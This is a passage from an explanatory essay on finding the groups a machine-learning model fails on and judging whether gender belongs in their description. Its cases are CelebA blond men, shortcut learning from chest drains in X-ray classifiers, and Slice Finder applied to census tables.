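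Automatic tests of a description can't replace comparing the model's errors on women and men. If a model fails on everyone with brown hair, the description "women with brown hair" would probably still pass the test that Zhang and colleagues use. Nearly all the photos that best fit the description show brown hair, so the model makes more errors on photos that fit it better.

*What could go wrong?* looks for sentences that describe a model's failures but not its successes. These sentences can also mention gender even when the model has no conditional gender gap. In the earlier example with 10,000 people, model A has no such gap, but women make up 55% of its errors and 49% of its correct answers, only because more women than men have brown hair.

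### What a wrong fix costs

A mistaken description can lead people to waste money on the wrong photos. It can also lead them to make the model worse. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* when they corrected models using groups that showed a gap but did not cause it.

One experiment used chest X-rays. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the researchers selected the training images so that patients with a pacemaker usually had the condition and patients without one usually didn't. This link held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies on pacemakers will be more accurate for the first sex on similar data, and a developer who sees the gap may try to fix it by balancing the numbers of women and men.

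Balancing the sexes can't remove the cause. If the developer gives the first sex a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the link holds for

0.95w + 0.80(1 − w)

of the training data. Whatever the weight, the result lies between 80% and 95%. To make the pacemaker useless as a clue, the developer needs 50%, which means balancing the combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis.

Alloula and colleagues tried four correction methods on four datasets. Grouping the data by the attribute that showed the gap, such as sex in the X-rays, made the models worse overall in 10 of 16 experiments. The table gives the average accuracy gap between those groups for the two methods that reweight the training data.

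| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 6.4 points |
| The attribute that shows the gap (such as sex) | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 7.5 points |
| The misleading clue and the correct answer | 3.2 points |
| All three attributes together | 2.0 points |

The increase from 6.4 to 7.2 is well within the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that balancing by sex widens the gap. But balancing by sex did no better than dividing the data at random. Alloula and colleagues advise developers who don't know the cause of a gap to consider leaving the model alone.

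In their CelebA experiment, gender was the misleading clue and smiling merely showed the gap. A reviewer who dismissed gender there and balanced the data by smiling would have made the opposite mistake, so their results don't mean that gender is usually the wrong group.

A fix can also make a model rely more on another misleading clue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. The background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Many methods that made models rely less on one of these clues made them rely more on the other.

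ImageNet, a standard photo collection, contains a natural example, since many of its training photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding the watermark to test photos raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for a standard model and by 52 points for a model trained to depend less on texture. Across all classes, however, the watermark reduced the second model's accuracy less than the standard model's.

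Fixes aimed at gender itself can also have side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to give unbiased answers to questions about gender. The models' average results also improved for most other attributes, but all three became less accurate on questions about physical appearance that didn't give enough information for a definite answer. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) reports that when researchers corrected image generators for one bias at a time, 29.4% of the corrections reduced variety along another dimension. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found side effects in language models, some helpful and some harmful. Developers may reasonably accept harmful side effects to correct a real gender bias, but if the report of bias was false, the fix can cause harm without correcting anything.

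A reviewer who still can't tell whether gender matters may not have to decide before correcting the model. In the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, using finer groups than necessary did little or no harm, and grouping by all three attributes gave the smallest gap. For the brown-hair failure, a developer could balance the training data by hair color, gender and correct answer together. This requires labels for hair and gender, but they don't have to be perfect. The reweighting methods lost accuracy when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still did better than no correction.

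## Blond men in CelebA, where gender does belong in the description

In the brown-hair example, the word "women" probably didn't belong in the description. CelebA also contains a failure that can't be described properly without gender. Models trained on its photos to recognize blond hair do badly on blond men, and researchers have used this failure as a test case since 2019.

### Accuracy in the four groups

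Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They trained a standard image classifier to tell blond people from everyone else, then measured its accuracy for each combination of hair color and gender. It classified 94.8% of people correctly overall, but only 41.1% of blond men, the worst group. A year later, Sohoni and colleagues got nearly the same result, with 95.7% accuracy overall and 40.3% for the worst group.

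Sohoni and colleagues also report that the accuracies of the four groups averaged 80.5%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the group sizes. These sizes, the average and the overall accuracy are enough to estimate the rest.

| Group | Training photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | about 98% (estimate for both non-blond groups together) |
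| Men, not blond | 66,874 | about 98% (same estimate) |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | about 86% (estimate) |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 40.3% |

The model therefore misclassifies about 60% of blond men but only about 14% of blond women, a conditional gender gap of roughly 46 points. In the brown-hair example, as Plumb and colleagues read it, that gap was zero.

If the model does equally well on non-blond women and non-blond men, it gets about 5% of all women and 3% of all men wrong. A reviewer who compared only these error rates would be misled into thinking the model was slightly worse for women, because blond men are so rare that their errors hardly affect the rate for men.

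### How the training data produce the failure

About 24% of the women in the training photos are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Being a man is therefore strong evidence against blond hair, but being a woman is only weak evidence about hair color, since most of the women aren't blond either. A model that called every man "not blond" would be right for 98% of men and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

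Even a model that looks at the hair can do badly on blond men if it also uses gender. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is blond are

odds = (blond ÷ not blond, among people of that gender) × (strength of the evidence from the hair)

The first factor is 0.32 for women and 0.021 for men. "Blond" is therefore the more likely answer for a woman only if her hair is at least about 3 times as typical of blond people as of others, while for a man it has to be about 48 times as typical. Light brown or badly lit hair might meet the threshold for a woman but not for a man. Using gender this way makes the model more accurate on average but less accurate on blond men.

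The standard model of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in the training photos, including blond men, and the failure appeared only in new photos. Holstege and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified simulation. The model sorts most examples by the misleading clue and fits the few exceptions using random details, which are useless on new data. A slice discovery method run on the training photos would have had almost no errors to work with.

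Holstege and colleagues also explain why a model might prefer such a clue to the hair itself. For a common type of classifier, they show that training favors solutions with a low value of

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where vₖ is how heavily the classifier relies on direction k in the space of vectors, and λₖ is how much the examples vary along that direction. Relying on a direction with a lot of variation costs little. Gender could well be such a direction in photos of faces, because it goes along with many visible features. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, the blond-hair label falls into the same cluster as lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard.

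### Is "men" the right word?

One possible objection is that photos of blond men are harder to classify, or that their labels are worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate, and people may well disagree about when a man counts as blond.

But a different way of training removes most of the gap. Sagawa and colleagues used *group DRO*, which minimizes the average loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over all photos. They also had to stop the model from fitting the training photos perfectly, because otherwise group DRO did no better than standard training. The resulting model classified at least 88.9% of each group correctly, and its overall accuracy fell by only two points. No training method could have achieved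 this if most photos of blond men were unrecognizable or mislabeled.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) still found the problem in CelebA and a similar benchmark of birds. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with standard training, while methods designed to protect the worst group averaged between 63% and 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because this paper retrained only the last layer of each network and excluded 33 of its 200 runs for falling below a minimum accuracy.

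The model may be reacting to lipstick or makeup and not to gender itself. Sagawa and colleagues repeated group DRO with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, in place of gender. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender and 37.8% with standard training. Lipstick is therefore a good stand-in for gender, but the experiment can't show which of the two the model uses, because they nearly always go together.

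"Blond men" still correctly describes who gets the errors, and the errors affect these men just as much if the cause turns out to be lipstick. An engineer choosing a repair would want to know whether lipstick is the cause, and could start by using CelebA's labels to compare the model's accuracy on blond women with and without lipstick.

### Why GEORGE had trouble finding blond men

GEORGE, the clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues, should have separated blond men from blond women easily. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a classifier's answer depends only on its vector for the photo. If blond men and blond women had the same distribution of vectors, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the vectors separate the two groups at least partly.

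Even so, the cluster that best matched the blond men consisted mostly of women. For CelebA, GEORGE's automatic settings reduced each photo's vector to one number, which measures how far the photo lies on the right or wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to selecting the photos the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong.

That is a poor way to isolate blond men. *HSFM* (2026) reports 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women in the test set. At the error rates above, the model misclassifies about 107 of the men and 350 of the women. Three-quarters of the misclassified blond people are therefore women, even though the error rate is about four times as high for men.

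GEORGE's clusters also made the failure look milder than it was. Accuracy was 56.7% on the worst cluster, but only 40.3% on blond men.

Sohoni and colleagues got much better clusters when they took the vectors from BiT, an image model that other researchers had trained on a huge collection of photos. Retraining the classifier with these clusters raised its worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they reached with the true gender labels. But a user without those labels wouldn't have known to switch to BiT, because its vectors scored lower on the measure GEORGE uses to choose between sets of vectors and gave worse results on the other three datasets.

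BiT helped because its vectors separate women from men. Among people who weren't blond, the clusters matched gender with about 95% accuracy. As with CLIP, that separation could also split a brown-hair failure by gender when gender had nothing to do with it, so a reviewer can't avoid both mistakes by choosing the right vectors.

### Blond men on a map, and blond women playing sports

Plumb and colleagues found the blond men more easily. On PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map of the blond photos used to train an ordinary classifier, the men were clearly visible as a region of low confidence. The map came from the classifier's own vectors, so those vectors contained the information that GEORGE lost by keeping only one number per photo.

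The researchers were looking for blond men, but they also noticed a second region of low confidence, which they labeled "blond women playing sports".

If the classifier relies on makeup and long, loose hair to recognize blond people, it may fail on women playing sports for the same reason it fails on men. The most accurate single description of both groups might then be something like "blond people who don't look the way most blond women in CelebA look". This is speculation, and the errors on women playing sports could equally be a separate problem, caused by helmets, motion blur or small faces.

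A reviewer shouldn't combine the men and the sportswomen into "blond people" just because both sexes are then represented, since most blond people in CelebA are women for whom the classifier works fairly well.

### How FACTS looks for groups like this

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method specifically for failures caused by a misleading correlation. It searches for *bias-conflicting slices*, groups in which the usual link between a clue and the answer doesn't hold. In CelebA, men usually aren't blond, so the one bias-conflicting slice is blond men.

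The method first makes the problem worse on purpose. It trains a new model with a heavy penalty on large weights:

classification loss + λ‖W‖²

Here W stands for the model's weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty restricts the model to simple rules, such as "men aren't blond". FACTS chooses λ without knowing the clue, by trying several values and keeping the one for which the model's confidence in the correct answer varies most within each class. High variation suggests that the model is confidently right about the typical members of a class and confidently wrong about the exceptions.

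FACTS then clusters the photos of each class separately, using both CLIP's vectors and the biased model's raw scores for each possible answer. Domino clusters all classes together and uses only the tested model's final predictions. FACTS sorts its slices by accuracy and shows the user the top photos from the least accurate ones.

On CelebA, nine of the top ten photos in FACTS's best-matching slice showed blond men. Domino did equally well, and a third method, Failure Directions, got seven out of ten. The extra work in FACTS helped only on a harder benchmark of objects in unusual settings, where each class had five bias-conflicting slices. With the strongest correlation on that benchmark, top-ten precision was 0.62 for FACTS and 0.27 for Domino.

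So finding some blond men is no longer difficult. But nine photos are only 5% of the test set's 180 photos of blond men. Yenamandra and colleagues report recall only for the harder benchmark, where it was 0.34 for FACTS and 0.15 for Domino.

FACTS has an advantage for questions about gender because the biased model's scores should separate women from men only if gender, or something correlated with it, helps predict the answer in the training data. Otherwise, those scores shouldn't lead FACTS to split a slice by gender, though CLIP's vectors still might.

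The drawback is that the biased model isn't the model under review. Yenamandra and colleagues want to find underrepresented groups even when the original model has memorized them and makes no errors on them. An engineer who had already fixed the problem with group DRO could run FACTS on the same training data and get blond men again. The slice is a good reason to check the model's accuracy on blond men, but not proof that the model fails on them.

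### What an over-broad description would hide

Suppose a reviewer reads the warning about Domino's pictures and decides always to replace "men" and "women" with "people". Shown a slice of blond men, the reviewer would report that the model has trouble with blond people.

The report isn't exactly false, because the model does worse on blond people than on others. But the model is about 83% accurate on all blond people, so the report gives an error rate of about 17%, while the rate for blond men is 60%. Checking the description on new photos wouldn't necessarily correct the report. An accuracy of 83% is only about 13 points below the model's overall accuracy, and Johnson and colleagues required a 20-point drop in their study. A team using a similar cutoff might decide there was no serious problem.

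The broad description also means that the repair requires more photos. If a team collected new photos of blond people with the same proportion of men as the training data, it would need about 17,500 photos to get 1,000 of men.

A repair that targets too broad a group can still help. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE's original clusters did worse than group DRO with hair color as the only grouping. Grouping by hair color makes all blond people, including blond men, count for more in training. A correct grouping can therefore be more useful than a noisy one even if it is broader, but adding the true gender labels brought accuracy to 89.3%.

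Seeing both sexes among the failures doesn't make it safe to drop gender either. *HSFM* includes a version of the benchmark with 5,000 training photos each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women. A model that relies on gender would tend to fail on both rare groups. In a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, the errors on blond men and non-blond women could balance out, leaving no overall gender gap. A reviewer who pooled the two slices would see both sexes and all hair colors, and might wrongly conclude that gender had nothing to do with the failures.

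Comparing blond men with blond women would reveal the problem in either version. The gap in CelebA is 46 points, so it takes few photos to detect. With 20 new photos of each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 points.

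## Chest X-rays, where the gap between the sexes is real and its cause is in question

Studies had found that some chest X-ray classifiers diagnosed certain conditions better in one sex, but nobody knew why. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used slice discovery to look for a reason. They concluded that models trained to detect a collapsed lung were relying on chest drains visible in the images, and that much of the gap arose because drains are not equally common in women and men.

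### The gap and the first attempts to explain it

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained classifiers for 14 conditions on about 112,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% and tested each model on women and men separately. Models did worse on whichever sex was missing from training. Models trained on an equal mix did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

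The study was about training data, but a shortage of women in that data couldn't be the whole explanation for its results on collapsed lungs. Even a model trained only on women did worse on women than on men.

Breast tissue was an obvious possible cause of the gap. It casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which can mislead human radiologists too, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this by cropping the bottom two-fifths from every X-ray, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

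Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so that test alone isn't decisive, but a second result is harder to explain by anatomy. On the NIH images, models detected collapsed lungs better in men, whatever the mix of sexes in training. On CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, they did better in women. If breast shadows were the main cause, the gap should have gone the same way in both collections. When Weng and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images.

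Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gaps between groups without knowing their cause. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, they compared nine methods on CheXpert and a third collection, MIMIC-CXR. None improved results for the worst-off group more than simple balancing, which trains the model on equal numbers from each group, and gaps remained after balancing. Methods that forced error rates to be equal did so by making the model worse for everyone. They also had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that a program had labeled "no finding". The program was right only 64% of the time, but about equally often for women and men, so these wrong labels are unlikely to explain a gap between the sexes.

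### How a chest drain misleads a model

Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found it in NIH images, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) confirmed it with models trained on CheXpert. The AUC was 0.85 when all the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the same models scored 0.81 and 0.66.

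The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Kina and Petersen (2026) show in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* how badly a drain can distort that ranking. They trained a model on CheXpert images in which 75% of the patients with collapsed lungs had drains. Its AUC was 0.995 when every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. When they reversed this, the AUC fell to 0.23, which means that 77% of the time the model gave a higher score to a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung than to an untreated patient with a collapsed lung.

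Kina and Petersen explain the shortcut as a matter of starting assumptions. If collapsed lungs are common among patients with drains and rare among the rest, a model trained in the usual way learns a separate starting probability for each group. Their correction removes that difference. With 50% as the common starting point, it amounts to

new odds = old odds × (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of patients in the group who have the condition. Suppose π is 75% with a drain and 25% without, and the model gives two patients, one from each group, a 50% chance of a collapsed lung. After the correction, the patient with the drain has a 25% chance and the patient without one has a 75% chance.

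A correction of this kind brought the AUC to 0.73 on both test sets, down from 0.995 on one and up from 0.23 on the other. The model had reached 0.995 largely by detecting drains, but the rise from 0.23 shows that it had also learned something about the lungs.

### What the slices pointed to

Olesen and colleagues trained classifiers on NIH and CheXpert images, with one X-ray per patient and equal numbers of women and men. They excluded from training the 3,543 NIH X-rays and 972 CheXpert X-rays that had drain labels. The excluded NIH X-rays all showed collapsed lungs, while the CheXpert ones included cases with and without the condition.

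Their slice discovery method uses only information available to the classifier's final layer. It takes the classifier's own vector for each image and compresses it to 128 numbers with an extra layer, trained on the same diagnosis task. It then clusters the patients with the condition separately from those without it, so that each cluster contains only one type of error. To rank the clusters, the researchers used the *Brier score*, the average of

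(p − y)²

where p is the model's estimated probability of the condition and y is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Giving a 90% chance to a patient without the condition adds 0.81 to the sum, while giving that patient a 10% chance adds only 0.01. To avoid picking a small cluster that scored badly by luck, they chose as worst the one whose score was highest at the favorable end of its margin of error.

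Sex played no part in the clustering. The researchers compared the best and worst slices for other diseases and for drains, and found that the share of patients with drains differed. One sentence in the paper says that the worst slices had fewer drains than average among patients without a collapsed lung, and more among patients with one. This is probably a slip, because a model that relies on drains would show the opposite pattern, and the direct comparisons also point the other way. The models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, in both sexes and both collections, whether or not the lung had collapsed. Brier scores were worse for patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and for patients with a drain but no collapsed lung.

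The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. After looking through the slices, they suspected that heart-monitor (ECG) cables were a factor, so they labeled 100 images from each of four slices.

| Patients | ECG cables in the best slice | ECG cables in the worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

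These differences, which the researchers found by labeling only 400 images, are far too large to be chance and are strong evidence that the model associates cables with atelectasis. But Olesen and colleagues didn't report how often women and men had cables, so the link between cables and the gap between the sexes is still a guess.

### Why drains could favor men in one collection and women in the other

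For drains, they did have counts by sex.

| Share of patients with a drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH images, men with collapsed lungs have drains more often than women do, so a model that relies on drains will detect the condition more easily in men. In CheXpert, among patients without the condition, more men than women have a drain that can cause a false alarm, so the model should do worse on men. The same shortcut therefore predicts better performance on men in NIH and on women in CheXpert, which is what Weng and colleagues had found. I think this agreement is the best reason to take the explanation seriously, because anatomy alone doesn't predict the reversal.

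Olesen and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by measuring the AUC for women and men in CheXpert, first with the natural share of drains and then with the shares made equal. The gap was statistically significant in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). They concluded that shortcut learning from drains causes a large part of the gap seen in earlier studies.

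That conclusion is reasonable for CheXpert but goes too far for NIH, where Weng and colleagues had found the large gaps. The balanced test needs drain labels for patients without the condition, and NIH had none. A rough calculation suggests that the drains in the first row of the table can't explain a large gap. If the model treats the sexes alike and the patients without the condition are comparable, each sex's AUC is

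d × (AUC with drains) + (1 − d) × (AUC without drains)

where d is the share of that sex's collapsed-lung patients who have drains. With the NIH scores of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, this comes to about 0.73 for men and 0.72 for women. Even if the AUC were 50 points higher with drains than without, the gap between the sexes would be only about 3.4 points. Either drains are also unevenly distributed among NIH patients without collapsed lungs, or something else contributes to the gap.

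The CheXpert test has limits too. A gap that stops being statistically significant hasn't necessarily disappeared, and 972 cases is a small sample for comparing four combinations of sex and diagnosis. Patients with drains have also been treated, and they may be sicker or have had their X-rays taken in bed. Equalizing the share of drains partly evens out these differences too, so the test can't isolate the effect of the drain. Editing drains into or out of the same X-rays would be a cleaner experiment. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that other diseases also differed between the best and worst slices, but they didn't explore that explanation.

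An earlier result also counts against the idea that drains explain the whole gap between the sexes. In each test by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, either all or none of the patients with collapsed lungs had drains, and none of the other patients did. Drains were therefore equally common in women and men, yet the AUC was generally higher for women. The researchers said this needed further investigation. Each test included 300 patients with collapsed lungs, so some of the difference could be chance.

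The drain labels are uncertain. People without medical training supplied some of them, and in CheXpert they discarded images they couldn't agree on. Both NIH figures in the table are also far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in images from the same collection.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since confirmed several times that models rely on drains to detect collapsed lungs. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with drains, and the sixth was no better than guessing at detecting them in another test. Performance differed less between women and men than between age groups.

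Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the vectors of one of these models, MedCLIP. On NIH images, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and the sexes showed no notable gap. This fits the drain explanation, since a model that depends little on drains should show little of any gap they cause. But this is only one model, and the automatic drain labels for patients without collapsed lungs were unreliable. The researchers inspected five such images, and three marked "no drain" did contain one.

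The most serious challenge to the gap itself comes from *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray classifiers and tested them on five collections, wherever the labels allowed. In four collections, including NIH and CheXpert, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between women and men. In the fifth, 8 of 54 did, and seven of those were for an enlarged heart.

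The same classifiers often had different false alarm rates for women and men. The difference was significant for 93 of 117 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 on CheXpert and none of the 54 on NIH. In most cases, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed diagnoses. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers should first look at the *decision threshold*, the score above which a model reports a condition. If one sex gets higher scores overall, a shared threshold will produce more false alarms and fewer misses for that sex, even when the model ranks patients equally well within each sex.

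This pattern could also arise if one sex had chest drains more often than the other, because a drain raises the model's score for patients with and without the condition. The study didn't look at drains, so this is only a possibility.

The researchers stress that their results also don't prove that the AUC is equal for women and men. The gap averaged across hospitals typically had to exceed about 3.5 points to count as significant, even before they corrected for the number of tests, so they could easily have missed a one-point gap caused by drains.

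By contrast, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in every dataset tested, with an AUC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women on CheXpert. The direction and size of the gap evidently depend on the model, the condition and the choice of patients. None of these later studies compared women and men with equal shares of drains, so the central test in *Slicing Through Bias* has still not been replicated.

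Slice discovery on real X-rays has given some indirect support to the view that sex isn't the main dividing line. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes groups of CheXpert patients for whom accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. The low-accuracy groups did not match patient demographics, and accuracy was not that low for any group defined by a recorded attribute such as sex. A follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), forms the groups on one set of patients and measures the gaps on another. This is a useful safeguard because a method that searches for failing groups will usually find bigger gaps than a fixed division into women and men.

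### Three claims about a gap

People often treat three different claims as one when they discuss results like these.

Anyone with the correct diagnoses and the patients' recorded sex can check the claim that a model performs worse for one sex, and that claim can be true whatever the cause. For collapsed lungs, the evidence supports it for some models and X-ray collections, but the disadvantaged sex varies.

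**"The model performs worse because of sex"** means that the result would change if the patient's sex were different and everything else stayed the same. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this by its standard name, a *controlled direct effect*. Some X-ray models do use sex in this way. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) used CheXpert data in which fluid around the lungs was correlated with the patient's sex. When the correlation was reversed in the test data, the models' reliance on sex became obvious, and a model trained on rebalanced data had an AUC 38% higher than the original.

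Olesen and colleagues argue that the model performs worse because of something unequally distributed between the sexes. If they are right, there is an overall gap but little or no conditional gap between women and men who have the same diagnosis and drain status. Their CheXpert result supports this claim but does not prove it.

The last two claims can be hard to tell apart. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) examines Sybil, a model that estimates cancer risk from CT scans and performed better for women, although 58% of its data came from men. The gap persisted when the researchers controlled separately for weight and other possible explanations, but it did not consistently persist when they controlled for height. Height may be part of the cause, but it is so closely tied to sex that few women and men can be matched on it.

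### Why an indirect cause still harms patients

Suppose a model misses 10% of collapsed lungs in patients with drains and 40% in patients without them, regardless of sex. At the NIH drain rates, it would miss about 272 of every 1,000 women with the condition and 252 of every 1,000 men. It would miss 20 more women per 1,000 even though it is equally likely to miss the condition in a woman and a man with the same drain status.

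The difference is larger among patients without drains, who are untreated and most need the diagnosis. The model misses 229 of these women and 202 of these men. Real models can do even worse on such patients. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), simple classifiers built on large medical image models did no better than guessing at detecting small lung collapses in patients without drains.

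None of these studies established why women with collapsed lungs had fewer drains in the NIH images. The women may have had smaller collapses that needed no drain. But if doctors were slower to treat women with the same condition, the model would be adding to an existing inequality, and describing the cause as "drains, not sex" would leave out that sex affected who got a drain.

Knowing the cause helps in choosing a repair. As in the pacemaker experiment, balancing women and men in the training data would leave the misleading link in place. A separate threshold for women might bring their number of missed diagnoses closer to the men's, but the model would still rank untreated patients too low. Correcting for drains addresses the error itself and can also help untreated men. Kina and Petersen's method requires the hospital to tell the model whether each patient has a drain, but not the patient's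 sex. They measured its benefit for patients with and without drains, so a hospital that adopted it would still need to check whether the gap between women and men had closed.

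## Data tables, where gender is one column among many

With chest X-rays, researchers had to label the drains by hand before they could compare women and men properly. Many other models work on data tables, in which each row is a person and the columns record things like sex, age and marital status. If hair color is also a column, a program can filter on two columns to find every brown-haired man and calculate the model's error rate for that group. It can do the same for any other combination.

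A slice of a table is a set of conditions joined by "and", such as "sex = female and hair = brown". A table can have many thousands of slices, so the program has to choose which to report. Choosing those with the highest error rates tends to add irrelevant conditions. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) explain why in *Looking for Trouble*. A group's error rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so however you divide the group, at least one part has an error rate as high as the whole group's or higher. Suppose a model fails equally often on brown-haired women and brown-haired men. In any real sample, one sex will probably have a slightly higher error rate by chance, and the slice that combines that sex with brown hair will rank above the slice for brown hair alone.

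### Slice Finder: general descriptions first

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a search called Slice Finder that prefers descriptions with fewer conditions. It starts with every single condition, such as "female" or "married". For each slice S, it compares the model's average loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions) with the average loss on everyone else, S′. The result is an *effect size*:

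φ = √2 × (loss in S − loss in S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

The σ² terms are the variances of the losses in the two groups. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The user sets a minimum effect size, and Slice Finder runs a significance test on each slice that reaches it, largest first, to rule out differences that chance could easily produce.

Slice Finder lists the slices that pass both tests. It adds a further condition only to slices that failed, and it skips any combination inside a slice already on the list. So if "brown hair" passes, Slice Finder never tests "women with brown hair". The search ends when the list is as long as the user requested or nothing is left to test.

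Chung and colleagues tried this on census records of about 30,000 people, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the top five slices, with "male" added for comparison.

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |
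| Male (not in the top five) | about 20,000 | 0.28 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat "male" as a sign of possible discrimination, because sex is a sensitive attribute and they consider its effect size of 0.28 high. That is small by the rule of thumb, and data in their own table suggest that marriage may explain it. About 62% of the men are husbands, while only 14% of the women are wives. The average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, a gap of 0.19. If losses vary about equally within all these groups, the effect size for "married" means that married people have an average loss about 0.39 higher than everyone else. The difference in marriage rates would then produce a gap of 0.48 × 0.39, or 0.19, the whole gap between men and women. The calculation is rough, but the result looks a lot like the brown-hair case, with marriage in place of hair color.

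Husbands have a higher effect size than wives, but that doesn't mean the model does worse on husbands. Slice Finder compares each slice with everyone outside it, and for wives that includes all 12,463 husbands. On the same rough assumption, the average loss would be about 0.65 for wives and 0.56 for husbands, so among married people the model may do worse on women.

A reviewer should compare wives with husbands directly. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairness measure based on the same idea, which requires married men and married women to have the same chance of a favorable prediction. In the paper's example, marital status is a "legitimate" factor. Whether it is legitimate for a given decision is a moral or legal question, so slice discovery cannot settle it.

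Chung and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that a gap in accuracy between two groups means the model has different error rates for people with the same true outcome. A model might correctly classify 60% of high earners and 95% of low earners, whatever their sex. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, it would correctly classify 84.5% of men and 91.5% of women.

### When a general description hides a bias

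Slice Finder's preference for short descriptions works well when gender doesn't matter, but it can hide a bias when gender does. The two invented models from the Domino example show both cases. Each model gets 40% of brown-haired women wrong. Model A also gets 40% of brown-haired men wrong, while model B gets only 10% of them wrong, the same as for people with other hair colors.

If each error counts as a loss of 1, "brown hair" has an effect size of 0.74 for model A and 0.54 for model B. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, Slice Finder reports "brown hair" for both models and never tests brown-haired women. That is correct for model A but conceals model B's gender bias. With a minimum of 0.6, "brown hair" falls below the threshold for model B, so the search continues and finds "women with brown hair", which has an effect size of 0.74. The program has a slider for the minimum, and a reviewer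 would do well to raise it and see whether gender appears.

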